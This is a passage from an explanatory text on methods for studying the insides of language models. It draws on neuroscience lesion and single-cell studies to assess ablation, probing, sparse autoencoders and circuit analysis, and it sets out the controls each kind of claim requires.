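|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 99% | 92% |
| Lesion A | 90% | 43% |
| Lesion B | 60% | 91% |

If lesion B had also made every step less reliable, a grammar score of 60 per cent would imply a sum score of about 2 per cent. More generally, if both scores rose with one quantity, such as the amount of working machinery left, the lesion that left more of it would leave both scores at least as high as the other lesion did. But the model does better at grammar after lesion A and better at sums after lesion B, so no single quantity of this kind explains the table. Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation.

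Patients with Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia are a rough example, since Broca's affects speech more and Wernicke's affects comprehension more. The separation is partial, because people with Broca's aphasia also have some trouble understanding. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) reports that later lesion and brain-scan studies link a frontal region to grammar and temporal regions to meaning, and describes these brain systems as partially dissociable.

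### Crossed deficits without separate modules

Many neuropsychologists took double dissociations as evidence for modules, meaning separate parts that each do one job. In the 1990s, researchers tested this inference by damaging small simulated networks whose construction they knew completely.

In *Lesioning an Attractor Network* (1991), Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a network to map a word's spelling to its meaning. They were modelling deep dyslexia, a reading disorder in which a patient may read "peach" as "apricot" and also confuse words that look alike, such as "cat" and "cot". In an attractor network, the units keep changing each other's activity until it settles into a stable pattern, which here represented a meaning. After damage, the activity sometimes settled into the pattern for a neighbouring word. Single lesions produced both kinds of error, so a patient who makes both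 need not have damage to two separate parts.

Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, compared how damage to a neural network affected its reading of concrete and abstract words. Damage to the connections leading from spelling to meaning impaired abstract words more. Severe damage to the "clean-up" connections, which help the network's activity settle, impaired concrete words more. This was a double dissociation, but the network had no separate parts for concrete and abstract words. All the words used both sets of connections. Concrete words relied more on the clean-up process because they had richer meanings, with more features to support one another.

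Plaut (1995) examined this result further in *Double Dissociation without Modularity* and concluded that the specialisation behind the crossed deficits did not correspond in any obvious way to the structure of the network. He also found that lesions of the same kind and size had different effects depending on which connections happened to be removed. This is a reason for caution about theories based on a single striking patient.

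A double dissociation is therefore good evidence that two tasks depend differently on the damaged parts, but weaker evidence that each task has its own module. Modules are even harder to infer in language models, because nobody designed their parts to do particular jobs and thousands of tasks use the same weights.

### Artificial aphasias

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, lesioned five general-purpose models with about one billion parameters each. Parameters are the numbers a network learns in training. Most of them are in weight matrices, the tables by which a layer multiplies its input. Each layer of these models has four weight matrices for attention and three for its feed-forward network. Each lesion changed 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the numbers in one matrix to zero. The researchers made 2,528 lesions and collected 112,426 outputs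 to prompts that asked the models to describe a scene, repeat a word or answer a simple question. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked each output for 21 symptoms taken from clinical tests of aphasia.

Some of the outputs look like the speech of patients with brain damage. After one lesion to an attention matrix, a model describing a scene wrote "The boy is pushing the girl" over and over. After a feed-forward lesion in the first layer, a model wrote little except "the". The damage depended on which weights the researchers zeroed. In one model, zeroing a particular attention matrix in each of the first 13 layers cut replies to about a tenth of their normal length, whereas zeroing the same number of randomly chosen weights left the length unchanged.

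At least one symptom appeared in 59.4 per cent of outputs after feed-forward lesions and 56.8 per cent after attention lesions. Feed-forward lesions led more often to vague, formulaic or off-topic text. Roll and colleagues report that attention lesions disproportionately affected fluency and the form of words, although false starts, one of their fluency symptoms, were more common after feed-forward lesions. Across all 21 symptoms, the two profiles differed by 3.73 percentage points, and by 8.05 points when the lesion removed the whole matrix.

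This difference is reliable on average but too small to diagnose individual lesions. The researchers trained a classifier to tell from one lesion's symptoms whether it had damaged attention or the feed-forward network. On a model it had not seen, the classifier was 55.3 per cent accurate, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Because feed-forward matrices are much larger, zeroing one removes far more of the model, so the researchers also compared lesions that disturbed the model's predictions and internal state by similar amounts. The two profiles still differed.

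The symptoms also varied with the depth of the damage. Missing function words and overly short sentences were most common after damage to the earliest layers, and several problems with meaning peaked in the first half of the model. Malformed words and halting phrases peaked about 60 per cent of the way through. Lesions beyond about 70 per cent of the model's depth had almost no effect. The peak for malformed words is less certain than the others, because each symptom of this kind appeared, on average, in only 0.2 per cent of lesioned outputs.

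The researchers scored 6,000 samples of human speech in the same way, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. Difficulty finding words appeared in 22.2 per cent of the human samples but 0.3 per cent of the model outputs. Repetition loops appeared in 10.9 per cent of the human samples and 43.4 per cent of the model outputs. Human symptoms also tended to occur in the familiar combinations. In a subset labelled by speech specialists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, compared with none of 255 model texts.

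Many of the models' errors were not due to the lesions. On free-text prompts, the average rate of symptoms such as looping and drifting off topic was 33.4 per cent in lesioned models and 32.3 per cent in intact ones. These models always chose the most probable next token, which often makes small models repeat themselves. In one model, loops after a feed-forward lesion disappeared when the researchers sampled tokens more freely and penalised repetition.

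*Component-Level Lesioning* claims that damaged models reproduce recognisable types of human aphasia. Roll and colleagues found some resemblance, but only one pairing of lesion and aphasia type remained statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Lesions to the attention key matrix produced a profile similar to anomic aphasia, in which people speak fluently but struggle to find words. The similarity was 0.81, where 1 means an identical pattern. The same lesions scored 0.70 for similarity to speakers without aphasia, so the match is weak evidence that the model has a human-like disorder.

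Larger models were harder to damage. In a model with seven billion parameters, removing a matrix from a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. The difference between attention and feed-forward lesions returned only when the researchers damaged several layers at once. When they zeroed a quarter of the weights, loops appeared in 41 per cent of outputs after feed-forward lesions and 2 per cent after attention lesions. Finding no symptoms after damaging one layer therefore can't show that the layer plays no part in language. Results from billion-parameter models also may not carry over to much larger ones.

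### Searching for a lesion that produces a symptom

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reverses the procedure. Its researchers chose a type of aphasia first and then searched for attention heads whose removal would make a model's output resemble it. They trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia who were retelling *Cinderella* or explaining how to make a sandwich. They also gave it a class for "model scrambles", outputs that are broken in ways no patient's speech would be. The search then had three steps:

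1. Switch off each head on its own, and rank the heads by how strongly the output resembles the target type.
2. Switch off heads together in that order until the classifier gives the target a probability above 0.5.
3. Put heads back wherever the probability stays above 0.5 without them in the lesion.

This search reached the target in 38 of the 42 combinations of seven models, two stories and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia in general). Six methods that chose components without using the classifier each reached it in 2 to 10. Human experts agreed with the classifier on 90 per cent of the lesioned outputs, so quirks in the classifier don't fully explain the search's success.

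In the final lesions, which came from a wider set of 11 models, nearly every head was necessary. Leaving a single head out of the lesion undid the effect for 4,484 of 4,600 heads. The researchers explain that this follows largely from the search, which kept removing heads from the lesion for as long as the effect persisted. A search like that tends to end with a set in which every head is needed, whichever heads it starts with, so the result is weak evidence of a tightly organised circuit.

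A more informative test was to restore the heads' normal output while the model read the prompt, because the search had not already determined the result. Restoring all the heads in a lesion undid 53 of 54 lesions. Restoring a single head also usually moved the output off its target, but 80 per cent of the resulting texts were scrambled and only 13 per cent resembled normal speech. The heads therefore had a joint effect while the model was reading. The lesioned state was also fragile, since removing a random pattern from the model's activity undid 50 or 51 of the 54 lesions, depending on the pattern.

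The lesions do not separate the two classical types of aphasia. For the same model and story, the Broca and Wernicke lesions shared a median of 54 per cent of the heads in the smaller lesion. In total they shared 517 heads, about three times the number expected by chance. When the researchers gave the lesioned models other prompts, the outputs showed the targeted type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 cases, although the models did answer fewer simple questions correctly. The study's claim to have isolated language functions in "discrete structural circuits" is therefore too strong. The search found heads whose removal damages language in general and makes one particular answer resemble one type of aphasia.

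### Choosing the units before looking at the damage

Researchers can avoid much of this circularity by choosing components on one set of inputs and measuring the damage on another. Neuroscientists find the language areas of a person's brain by looking for regions that respond more when the person reads ordinary sentences than when they read lists of made-up words. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) ran the same comparison on 18 language models and selected the units that best distinguished the sentences from the lists. Ablating these units impaired performance on language tasks more than ablating the same number of other units.

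A lesion experiment needs a comparison with other units, because removing any large group might disrupt a model. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) uses a random ablation as the comparison and spreads its targeted lesions across layers, so that damage to one critical layer can't explain the result. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025) adds a second comparison group, the units that were least active during the task.

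The technique worked less well beyond language. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, report that AlKhamissi's group had mixed results with reasoning. They tried a different way of choosing units, using 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task they wrote pairs of problems with a small difference that changes the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave every feed-forward neuron a score:

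score = (activity on the original − activity on the alternative) × sensitivity of the answer to that neuron

A neuron scores highly if its activity differs between the two problems and the answer depends on that activity. For each task, the researchers replaced the activity of the top-scoring 0.1 per cent of neurons with values from the alternative problem, then measured accuracy on each of the other 45 tasks. They did this in six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

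After ablation, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in different domains. Ablating language neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks, but by less than half a point elsewhere. Ablating formal-reasoning neurons lowered accuracy by 32.0 points on other formal tasks and by 3.0 points in the other domains. This is a double dissociation, since each ablation lowered accuracy more in its own domain than in the other. Task difficulty doesn't explain it, because harder tasks would have suffered more under both ablations, and because the intact models did about equally well in all four domains, with averages between 81 and 85 per cent. Ablating social-reasoning neurons had weaker effects, lowering accuracy by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it.

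Tasks in one domain also share vocabulary, so the neurons might respond to words about people or objects and contribute little to reasoning. Han and colleagues tested this with GPT-2, an older model that uses such words but couldn't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons showed only a division between language and everything else. That makes vocabulary a less likely explanation, although GPT-2 differs from the newer models in many other ways.

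The researchers call this organisation modular and compare it with the human brain. However, two tasks in the same domain shared only 12.9 per cent of their top neurons on average, against 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains, so even tasks in the same domain overlap only loosely. Plaut's results also show that crossed deficits need not come from separate modules. The findings are compatible with the overlap between Broca and Wernicke lesions. Both types of aphasia are disorders of language, and a model could separate language from arithmetic without separating grammar from meaning.

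### Compensation after a lesion

Removing one component of a network changes how the rest behaves. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. The effect also occurred in models trained without dropout, a procedure that switches units off at random during training and might teach a network to build in redundancy.

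Some of this compensation, often called self-repair, happens because the model rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its next token. In an invented example, one head contributes 3 points to the score for the correct token and everything else contributes 27. The stream has a size of 10, so the rescaled score is 30 ÷ 10 = 3.0. If the stream stayed the same size, removing the head would lower the score to 2.7. But removing the head also shrinks the stream, say to 9.7, so the score falls only to 27 ÷ 9.7, or about 2.78. Rescaling has made up for more than a quarter of the expected loss, although no other component has taken over the head's job. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) estimates that rescaling can offset around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though the amount varies greatly between inputs.

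Because of self-repair, an ablation can underestimate what a component contributes in the intact model. If accuracy barely changes, the component may have contributed little, or later layers may have compensated for its loss. Researchers can help distinguish these cases by measuring the component's direct contribution to the output before removing it, or by also ablating the components likely to compensate.

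Experiments can also overstate how much an animal needs a brain region, as in the work on zebra finches by Otchy and others (2015) that Hu and colleagues describe. When researchers suddenly silenced one region involved in song, the birds' singing was disrupted at once. When they permanently destroyed the region, the singing got worse and then recovered. The sudden silencing had such an immediate effect because it disturbed downstream circuits that depended on the region's input.

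An ablated language model resembles the bird with a suddenly silenced brain area, even if the researchers delete the weights permanently. Its other weights stay fixed, so it has no period of recovery and can compensate only through how later layers process the altered residual stream. Further training could let the damaged model recover, but that would show only that the model can manage without the component, which the intact model might still have used.

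### Unfamiliar states and the choice of a replacement value

During training, later layers receive activity only from a complete network. A lesion can give them combinations of values they never received in training, so the resulting errors may reveal little about what the lesioned component normally does. Roll and colleagues acknowledge this problem and treat their symptom profiles as the results of a controlled stress test.

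The severity of the problem depends on the value that replaces the component's output. Suppose that a component always produces a number between 9 and 11, with an average of 10, and that later layers have adapted to this. There are three common ways to ablate it:

- Setting the output to zero takes away the variation between inputs and also the constant 10 on which later layers rely. The model may fail at everything, even if the variation carried little information.
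- Setting it to its average of 10 removes only the information that distinguishes one input from another.
- Copying in the value from a different input, perhaps 9.4, keeps the number in its usual range but makes it carry the wrong information.

A component can therefore seem vital under the first method and unimportant under the second. Both results are valid because the methods test different things. The second and third methods are usually more relevant to a claim about what a component computes, because a constant output can't help a model tell one problem from another.

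Han and colleagues obtained similar results with all three methods, which makes it unlikely that their double dissociation depends on the replacement value. Roll's group also report similar findings with averages, but their check was less demanding because they replaced weights with the average of the whole matrix, which was so close to zero that the effect was nearly the same as deleting them. When they used the average of each row or column instead, the difference between attention and feed-forward lesions was much less similar to the original one.

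The way a model generates its text can matter just as much. When the researchers sampled tokens more freely from one of Roll's models, the profile of attention lesions to the key matrix had a similarity of only 0.07 to the original profile. The profiles of two feed-forward matrices changed less, with similarities of 0.67 or more. A lesion result is most convincing when it persists through such changes, since they alter the procedure but not the component's supposed function.

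### Lesions and benchmarked abilities

A lesion can show that a model's score on a benchmark depends on a particular component. Suppose researchers find a component in each of the two hospital models that responds to the one-page form, and set its output to its average. If the layout model's agreement with the consultants drops from 96 to 60 per cent while the symptom model's stays at 96, they have good evidence that the layout model's score depended on the form. But they could have reached the same conclusion by retyping the letters.

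Lesion evidence is harder to replace when a benchmark covers a whole family of tasks. Researchers normally check convergent and discriminant validity by comparing scores across many models, but lesions let them check both within a single model. If two benchmarks both measure arithmetic, damage that lowers a model's score on one should usually lower its score on the other without affecting its scores on grammar tests, as happened in Han's experiments. If the model's score on a supposed arithmetic benchmark didn't fall after such damage, researchers would have reason to examine the benchmark more closely, because the model might be recalling the answers. Some researchers already use ablation to diagnose benchmarks in this way.

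Researchers still measure the damage from a lesion with a behavioural score, so flaws in the benchmark also affect the lesion results. If a test meant to measure social reasoning instead measures sensitivity to emotional words, a lesion that lowers the score may have removed only that sensitivity. A lesion also shows only what a model needs for the items on the test, and the same component may fail or be irrelevant on a new kind of problem.

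## Recordings from single units, stimulation and probes

A lesion can show that a system needs a part, but it reveals little about what the part does. To find that out, neuroscientists often record from single cells. They lower a fine electrode into an animal's brain, show the animal a series of stimuli, and count how often a neuron fires in response to each. The neuron's tuning curve plots its firing rate against some property of the stimulus, such as the angle of a bar. A neuron that fires much more for some stimuli than for others is selective for them.

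### Face cells in monkeys

Since the 1970s, neuroscientists have studied neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a visual region of the monkey brain, that respond more to faces than to other objects. A common measure of selectivity compares the average firing rates:

selectivity = (rate for faces − rate for other objects) ÷ (rate for faces + rate for other objects)

A neuron that fires 40 times a second for faces and 10 times a second for other objects scores (40 − 10) ÷ (40 + 10), or 0.6. One that fires equally for both scores 0.

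A high score has several possible explanations. The neuron may help the monkey recognise faces, it may receive the result after other neurons have recognised the face, or it may respond to something many faces share, such as a round outline. Showing the monkey clocks and footballs would test the last explanation. But researchers have to change the neuron's activity to find out whether it affects what the monkey sees.

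In 2006, Afraz and colleagues trained monkeys to judge whether noisy images showed a face. When the researchers passed a small current through sites whose neurons preferred faces, the monkeys became more likely to choose "face". The direction of the change is important because a general disturbance would tend to make the monkeys less accurate, whereas this current shifted their answers in the direction expected from the recordings.

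Stimulation has similar effects on other judgements. *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, reports that stimulating neurons in one visual area shifted monkeys' rough judgements of depth towards the depth those neurons preferred. In *Effects of Microstimulation in the Anterior Intraparietal Area during Three-Dimensional Shape Categorization*, Verhoef, Vogels and Janssen (2015) found that the effects on one monkey's choices and on two monkeys' reaction times depended on which shape the stimulated site preferred.

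Silencing neurons provides a further check. In *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior*, researchers injected a drug that silences neurons into one of the 12 areas of the monkey's face-processing network, and the monkeys became worse at detecting faces. Injections that missed the area and tests with other kinds of object showed that the impairment depended on where the drug was injected and what kind of object the monkeys had to detect.

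These experiments are good evidence that face-selective neurons contribute to seeing faces but, as Hu and colleagues point out, they don't show which computation the neurons perform. The effect of stimulating a site also depends on more than its preferred category. *It is not just the category* (Kumar, Mergan and Vogels, 2022) attributes the behavioural effects to a complex interaction of factors.

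### Selective units in neural networks

Recording from a neural network is much easier, because a computer can store the activity of every unit while the network processes thousands of images or texts. Barez and colleagues describe work from 2015 and 2016 in which researchers inspected by hand the units of recurrent networks, an older design for processing text. Some units tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation and line length, although nobody had trained the networks to track these separately. Researchers can also stimulate a unit by setting its activity to a high value.

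Selectivity is a poor guide to how much a unit matters. In 2018, Morcos and others switched off units in neural networks and found that the highly selective ones were not reliably the important ones. Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Dipani and Ratan Murty that supports this. But they also cite Bau and others, who found units with a recognisable meaning and showed that manipulating them changed a network's behaviour.

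These results are compatible, partly because overall accuracy can hide a specific effect. If the test images are evenly divided among 1,000 categories, a lesion to one unit that stopped the network from recognising one category would lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. An experimenter who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the unit was unimportant, even though the network needs it to recognise that category. Finding out whether a selective unit matters to a given behaviour therefore requires intervening on the unit and using a measure that can detect the effect on that behaviour.

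A unit's apparent meaning can also depend on which inputs the researchers chose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistics in the field, cites a study in which single BERT neurons falsely appeared to encode a concept.

Researchers may also miss information if they look only at selective units. In 2013, Rigotti and others studied neurons in the prefrontal cortex of monkeys. After excluding the neurons that were individually selective for a task feature, they could still read that feature from the combined activity of the rest. The invented example below shows how this can happen. A monkey does task A or task B after seeing a red or green cue.

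| | Firing rate of neuron 1 | Firing rate of neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task A, red cue | 10 | 10 |
| Task A, green cue | 2 | 2 |
| Task B, red cue | 2 | 10 |
| Task B, green cue | 10 | 2 |

Each neuron's firing rate averages 6 in both tasks, so neither neuron is selective for the task. But the two rates match in task A and differ in task B, so anyone who sees both can tell the tasks apart. Results like this led neuroscientists to study populations of neurons as well as individual cells.

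### Why one unit responds to several concepts

Many units in language models are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. The most common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has units by encoding each feature as a pattern across many units.

Suppose a layer has four units and each concept switches on two of them. Four units form six pairs, so the layer can represent six concepts. Snow might use units 1 and 2, taxes units 1 and 3, and violins units 1 and 4. A researcher who recorded only from unit 1 would find that it responds to snow, taxes and violins, which have no obvious connection. The code works as long as concepts appear one at a time. If two concepts that share no units appear together, all four units switch on, and any of three pairs of concepts could have produced that activity. A network can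 therefore represent many concepts this way only if few of them are active at once, which is plausible for language because most concepts are absent from most sentences.

The general version replaces pairs of units with directions, where a direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across all the units in a layer. The layer's activity is then a weighted sum of a few of these directions:

activity = *a*₁ × direction 1 + *a*₂ × direction 2 + …

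Most of the weights *a* are zero for any given word. But superposition isn't the only possible cause of polysemantic units. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) cites work suggesting that units can acquire several meanings incidentally, and notes that even units in an untrained network may respond to several concepts.

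Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that researchers train on a model's activations, usually from one layer at a time. Its encoder turns the activity into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, and its decoder uses the latents to rebuild the original activity. In a common version, training minimises the sum of two quantities:

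loss = reconstruction error + λ × total size of the latents

The second term keeps most latents at zero, and a larger λ makes them sparser. If training goes well, each latent should correspond to one concept. In early work on small transformers, researchers found latents for DNA sequences and legal terminology. Researchers have since applied the method to much larger models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet.

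Rebuilding the activity accurately doesn't guarantee that the latents match the model's own features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested this on artificial data made from 3,200 known features, packed into 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, four types of autoencoder each accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activity. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones. This bias is worrying for safety work, where the features of interest may be rare.

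### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers who already have a concept in mind can use a probe to look for it. As with face cells, a successful probe doesn't show that the rest of the system uses the information. Hu and colleagues report that researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. Ravichander and others found in 2021 that language models encode grammatical properties that their task doesn't require.

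In the hospital example, a probe might detect the one-page form in both models' activations because both process the whole letter, even though only the layout model bases its decision on that form.

Elazar and others introduced amnesic probing in 2021 to test whether a model uses the information a probe finds. They train a simple probe to find the direction that best separates, say, nouns from other words. They then subtract the part of each activation that lies along that direction, and repeat this until a new probe of the same kind can no longer tell them apart. Then they measure how much worse the model predicts words. They found that a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the model depended on the property it detected.

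Like other lesions, this method can remove more than its target, because properties tend to occur together. Removing information about nouns may also remove some about word order or position. Researchers usually compare the result with the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen directions. A more informative experiment changes the property, for example from singular to plural, and tests whether the model's next verb changes to match. This is closer to what Afraz's group did, because the experimenters predict what the new answer will be as well as that it will change.

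Even a successful intervention can wrongly tie a function to one part of a network. *Trading places*, an essay in the neuroscience magazine The Transmitter, describes these "localization illusions". Researchers can also sometimes produce the same change in a model's output by editing weights outside the part their experiments identified.

### The microprocessor experiment

These methods are hard to check on a brain or a language model because nobody knows the right answer in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tested such methods on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. A nearly identical chip ran Atari's video game console. Another team had used microscope photographs to work out how the chip's 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches, were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it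 exactly. They treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as its behaviours.

An engineer would explain the chip as a hierarchy. The chip repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, for example by sending two stored numbers to an arithmetic unit and saving their sum. The arithmetic unit is made of adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. A successful method should produce at least part of this explanation.

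| Method | Apparent finding | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing the wiring | The chip has several types of transistor | It has only one physical type |
| Lesioning single transistors | Some transistors serve only one game | They perform simple operations that aren't specific to a game |
| Plotting tuning curves | Some transistors respond to brightness on the screen | Their activity has no direct relation to brightness |
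| Averaging activity within regions | Regions have their own rhythms | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Testing whether activity in one region predicts later activity in another | In *Pitfall*, the accumulator, a store for results, doesn't influence the other registers | It does influence them |
| Reducing all activity to six components | Some components follow the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real, but don't explain how it processes instructions |

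In the lesion experiment, Jonas and Kording forced each transistor to stay on and checked whether the chip got as far as drawing the first picture of each game. Lesioning any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, any one of 200 stopped two, and any one of 186 stopped only one. Nearly half the transistors could be lesioned without any visible effect. The transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders. A lesion can stop one game and spare the others if only that game happens to need a particular operation while it starts up, and a fourth game might need it too. The results therefore don't show that any of the 186 is a *Donkey Kong* transistor or a *Space Invaders* transistor, though a pair of them might produce a double dissociation.

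The tuning curves were misleading in a different way. Jonas and Kording counted how often each transistor switched on shortly before the chip produced a dot of a given brightness. A few transistors were strongly tuned to brightness, with curves like those of neurons in the visual system. This is probably because the chip does different work at different stages of a game, and the screen's brightness also differs between those stages. A transistor's activity can therefore vary with brightness even though the transistor doesn't calculate it.

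There are several objections to applying the experiment's results to brains and neural networks. Neurons are noisier and more varied than transistors, with far more inputs, and brain areas may be more specialised than parts of a chip. Jonas and Kording acknowledge these differences, but reply that many of them should make the chip easier to understand, since it is small, predictable and open to any experiment. The tasks may also have been at fault. Starting a game involves many operations at once, and Jonas and Kording agree that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers can come closer to this with a language model, as Han and colleagues did by using pairs of problems that differed in one small detail.

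The chip runs whatever program it receives, and the rules of *Donkey Kong* are in the game's own memory, so nobody could find them by examining the processor. But a language model's weights contain much of what it has learned about doing particular tasks, so the model is more like the chip and the program together. It therefore makes more sense to look for parts that specialise in a task in a language model than in the chip. The experiment is still a good reason to distrust an explanation that relies on lesions or tuning across a few complex tasks, because such results can look just as convincing when the explanation is wrong.

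### Dead salmon and untrained networks

Some apparent mechanisms are due to chance. In 2009, Bennett and others put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. An analysis that was standard at the time found small regions of its brain where activity had a statistically significant relation to the task. A scan divides the brain into thousands of such regions, and the analysis tests each one. Even if none is related to the task, a 5 per cent threshold will pick out about 50 regions in every 1,000. The analysis did not correct for the number of tests, and adding that correction solves the problem.

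*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the demonstration with a version of BERT whose weights are random. This network had learned nothing, but some of its activity correlated with whether film-review sentences were positive or negative, and a probe could predict this better than chance. A correction for multiple tests would remove the correlations but not the probe's success, because the words themselves carry the information. "Awful" and "wonderful" produce different activity even in random layers, and a probe can learn to tell them apart.

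A better comparison is therefore with untrained networks of the same design, rather than with guessing. Researchers apply the same method to many randomised networks and calculate

*p* = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well as the trained one) ÷ (1 + number of random networks)

If 3 out of 100 random networks do as well, *p* is 4 ÷ 101, or about 0.04. This comparison made a large difference in three experiments. Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing in every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer's result was statistically distinguishable from those of 100 randomised versions. Probes for parts of speech did better than the random networks only in the middle layers.

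In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Pythia-160m, a small language model. Probes on the word embeddings, the lists of numbers the model starts with, accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in location. This fell to about 38 per cent after the embeddings passed through layers with random weights. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random layers. So training added something, but a probe's score without this comparison would have greatly exaggerated how much.

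Sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Heap and colleagues trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of these models with random weights. For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents and had another language model describe what activated each one. That model then used the description to judge whether the words marked in new passages were the ones that activated the latent. In the larger models, the descriptions worked about as well for the random networks as for the trained ones. They did no better than chance in a control that gave each word new random numbers every time it appeared.

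The trained and random networks still differed in their features. Latents from the random networks tended to respond to one word or a few, whatever the layer. In the trained networks, latents became less tied to particular words in later layers, as would be expected if they represented more abstract concepts. A feature that responds only to the word "Paris" is easy to describe, so a high score for descriptions doesn't show whether a network has learned anything more than the words. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more in trained models than in random ones. In earlier work on chess, other researchers found that autoencoders extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained transformers than from random ones.

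Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model but made part of the autoencoder random. When another model tried to describe their latents, these partly random versions scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. In a test of targeted edits to a model's knowledge, they scored 0.73, compared with 0.72. The similar editing scores matter because an intervention is supposed to be stronger evidence than a description. However, one version let each direction move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. The safest conclusion is that these scores aren't enough to validate an autoencoder's features, which may still be meaningful.

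### Controls for claims about mechanisms

A benchmark score has a fairly clear meaning. It measures how well a model does on a given set of tasks. Claims about what happens inside the model vary in strength, and each level of strength needs its own comparison.

| Claim | Evidence | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The activity contains information about a property | A probe predicts the property on new examples | The same probe trained with shuffled labels |
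| Training produced this information | The probe does better than it does on untrained networks | Random networks of the same design, including some that keep the trained word embeddings |
| The model uses the information | Changing it changes the answers in the predicted way | Equally large changes in random directions |
| A unit or latent represents a particular concept | It responds to the concept in varied inputs, and changing it affects related behaviour most | Similar inputs without the concept, other units, and unrelated tasks |

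Researchers also need to correct for the number of units, layers and concepts they tried, and to repeat the analysis with new data and different random seeds. Most of this takes little compute, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that many controls, such as shuffling labels or randomising a single block of layers, don't require retraining the model. The paper makes an exception for exploratory work, which looks for hypotheses to test later.

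A result can pass all these controls and still fit more than one mechanism. For instance, if either of two components can produce an answer on its own, experiments on one may lead researchers to an explanation that seems complete but leaves out the other. To settle such cases, researchers have to study how components work together.

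## Circuit analysis and how well its findings are confirmed

Circuit analysis is the study of how a network's components work together to produce one behaviour. Researchers choose a narrow task, find the components that affect the model's answers, and try to work out what each one does and which others it relies on. The classic example is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which describes a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete one type of sentence. OpenAI released this language model in 2019, and it has 12 layers of 12 heads each. Current models are orders of magnitude larger, so the work is now partly of historical interest. But Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, call this the most studied circuit in a language model, and its weaknesses are unusually well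 known.

### Indirect object identification

The model has to supply the next word of an unfinished sentence, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object of "gave". Wang and colleagues generated their sentences from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. A simple rule solves them all: find the names, discard the one that appears twice, and output the remaining one.

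A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and converts these scores into probabilities. The researchers measured the logit difference, the logit of the correct name minus that of the other name. It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 sentences, and a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". GPT-2 small gave the correct name the higher logit in 99.3 per cent of sentences.

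That figure compares only the two names. Other words could also follow "gave a drink to", and the correct name had an average probability of 49 per cent. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7 per cent for the same model on this task, probably because it counts an answer as correct only if the right name is the most probable of all tokens.

### Tracing the circuit backwards

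Activation patching requires two inputs that differ in the information under study. Wang and colleagues paired each sentence with a version containing three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to". The grammar is the same, but no name appears twice, so the rule no longer picks out an answer. To test one head, a researcher then does the following:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the logit difference.
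2. Run it on the three-name version and store the head's output.
3. Run it on the original sentence again, with the stored output in place of the head's own, and record the new logit difference.

The effect of the patch is the new logit difference minus the original one. If the difference falls from 3.5 to 2.0, for example, the effect is −1.5, so the head's normal output was increasing the logit difference in favour of "Mary".

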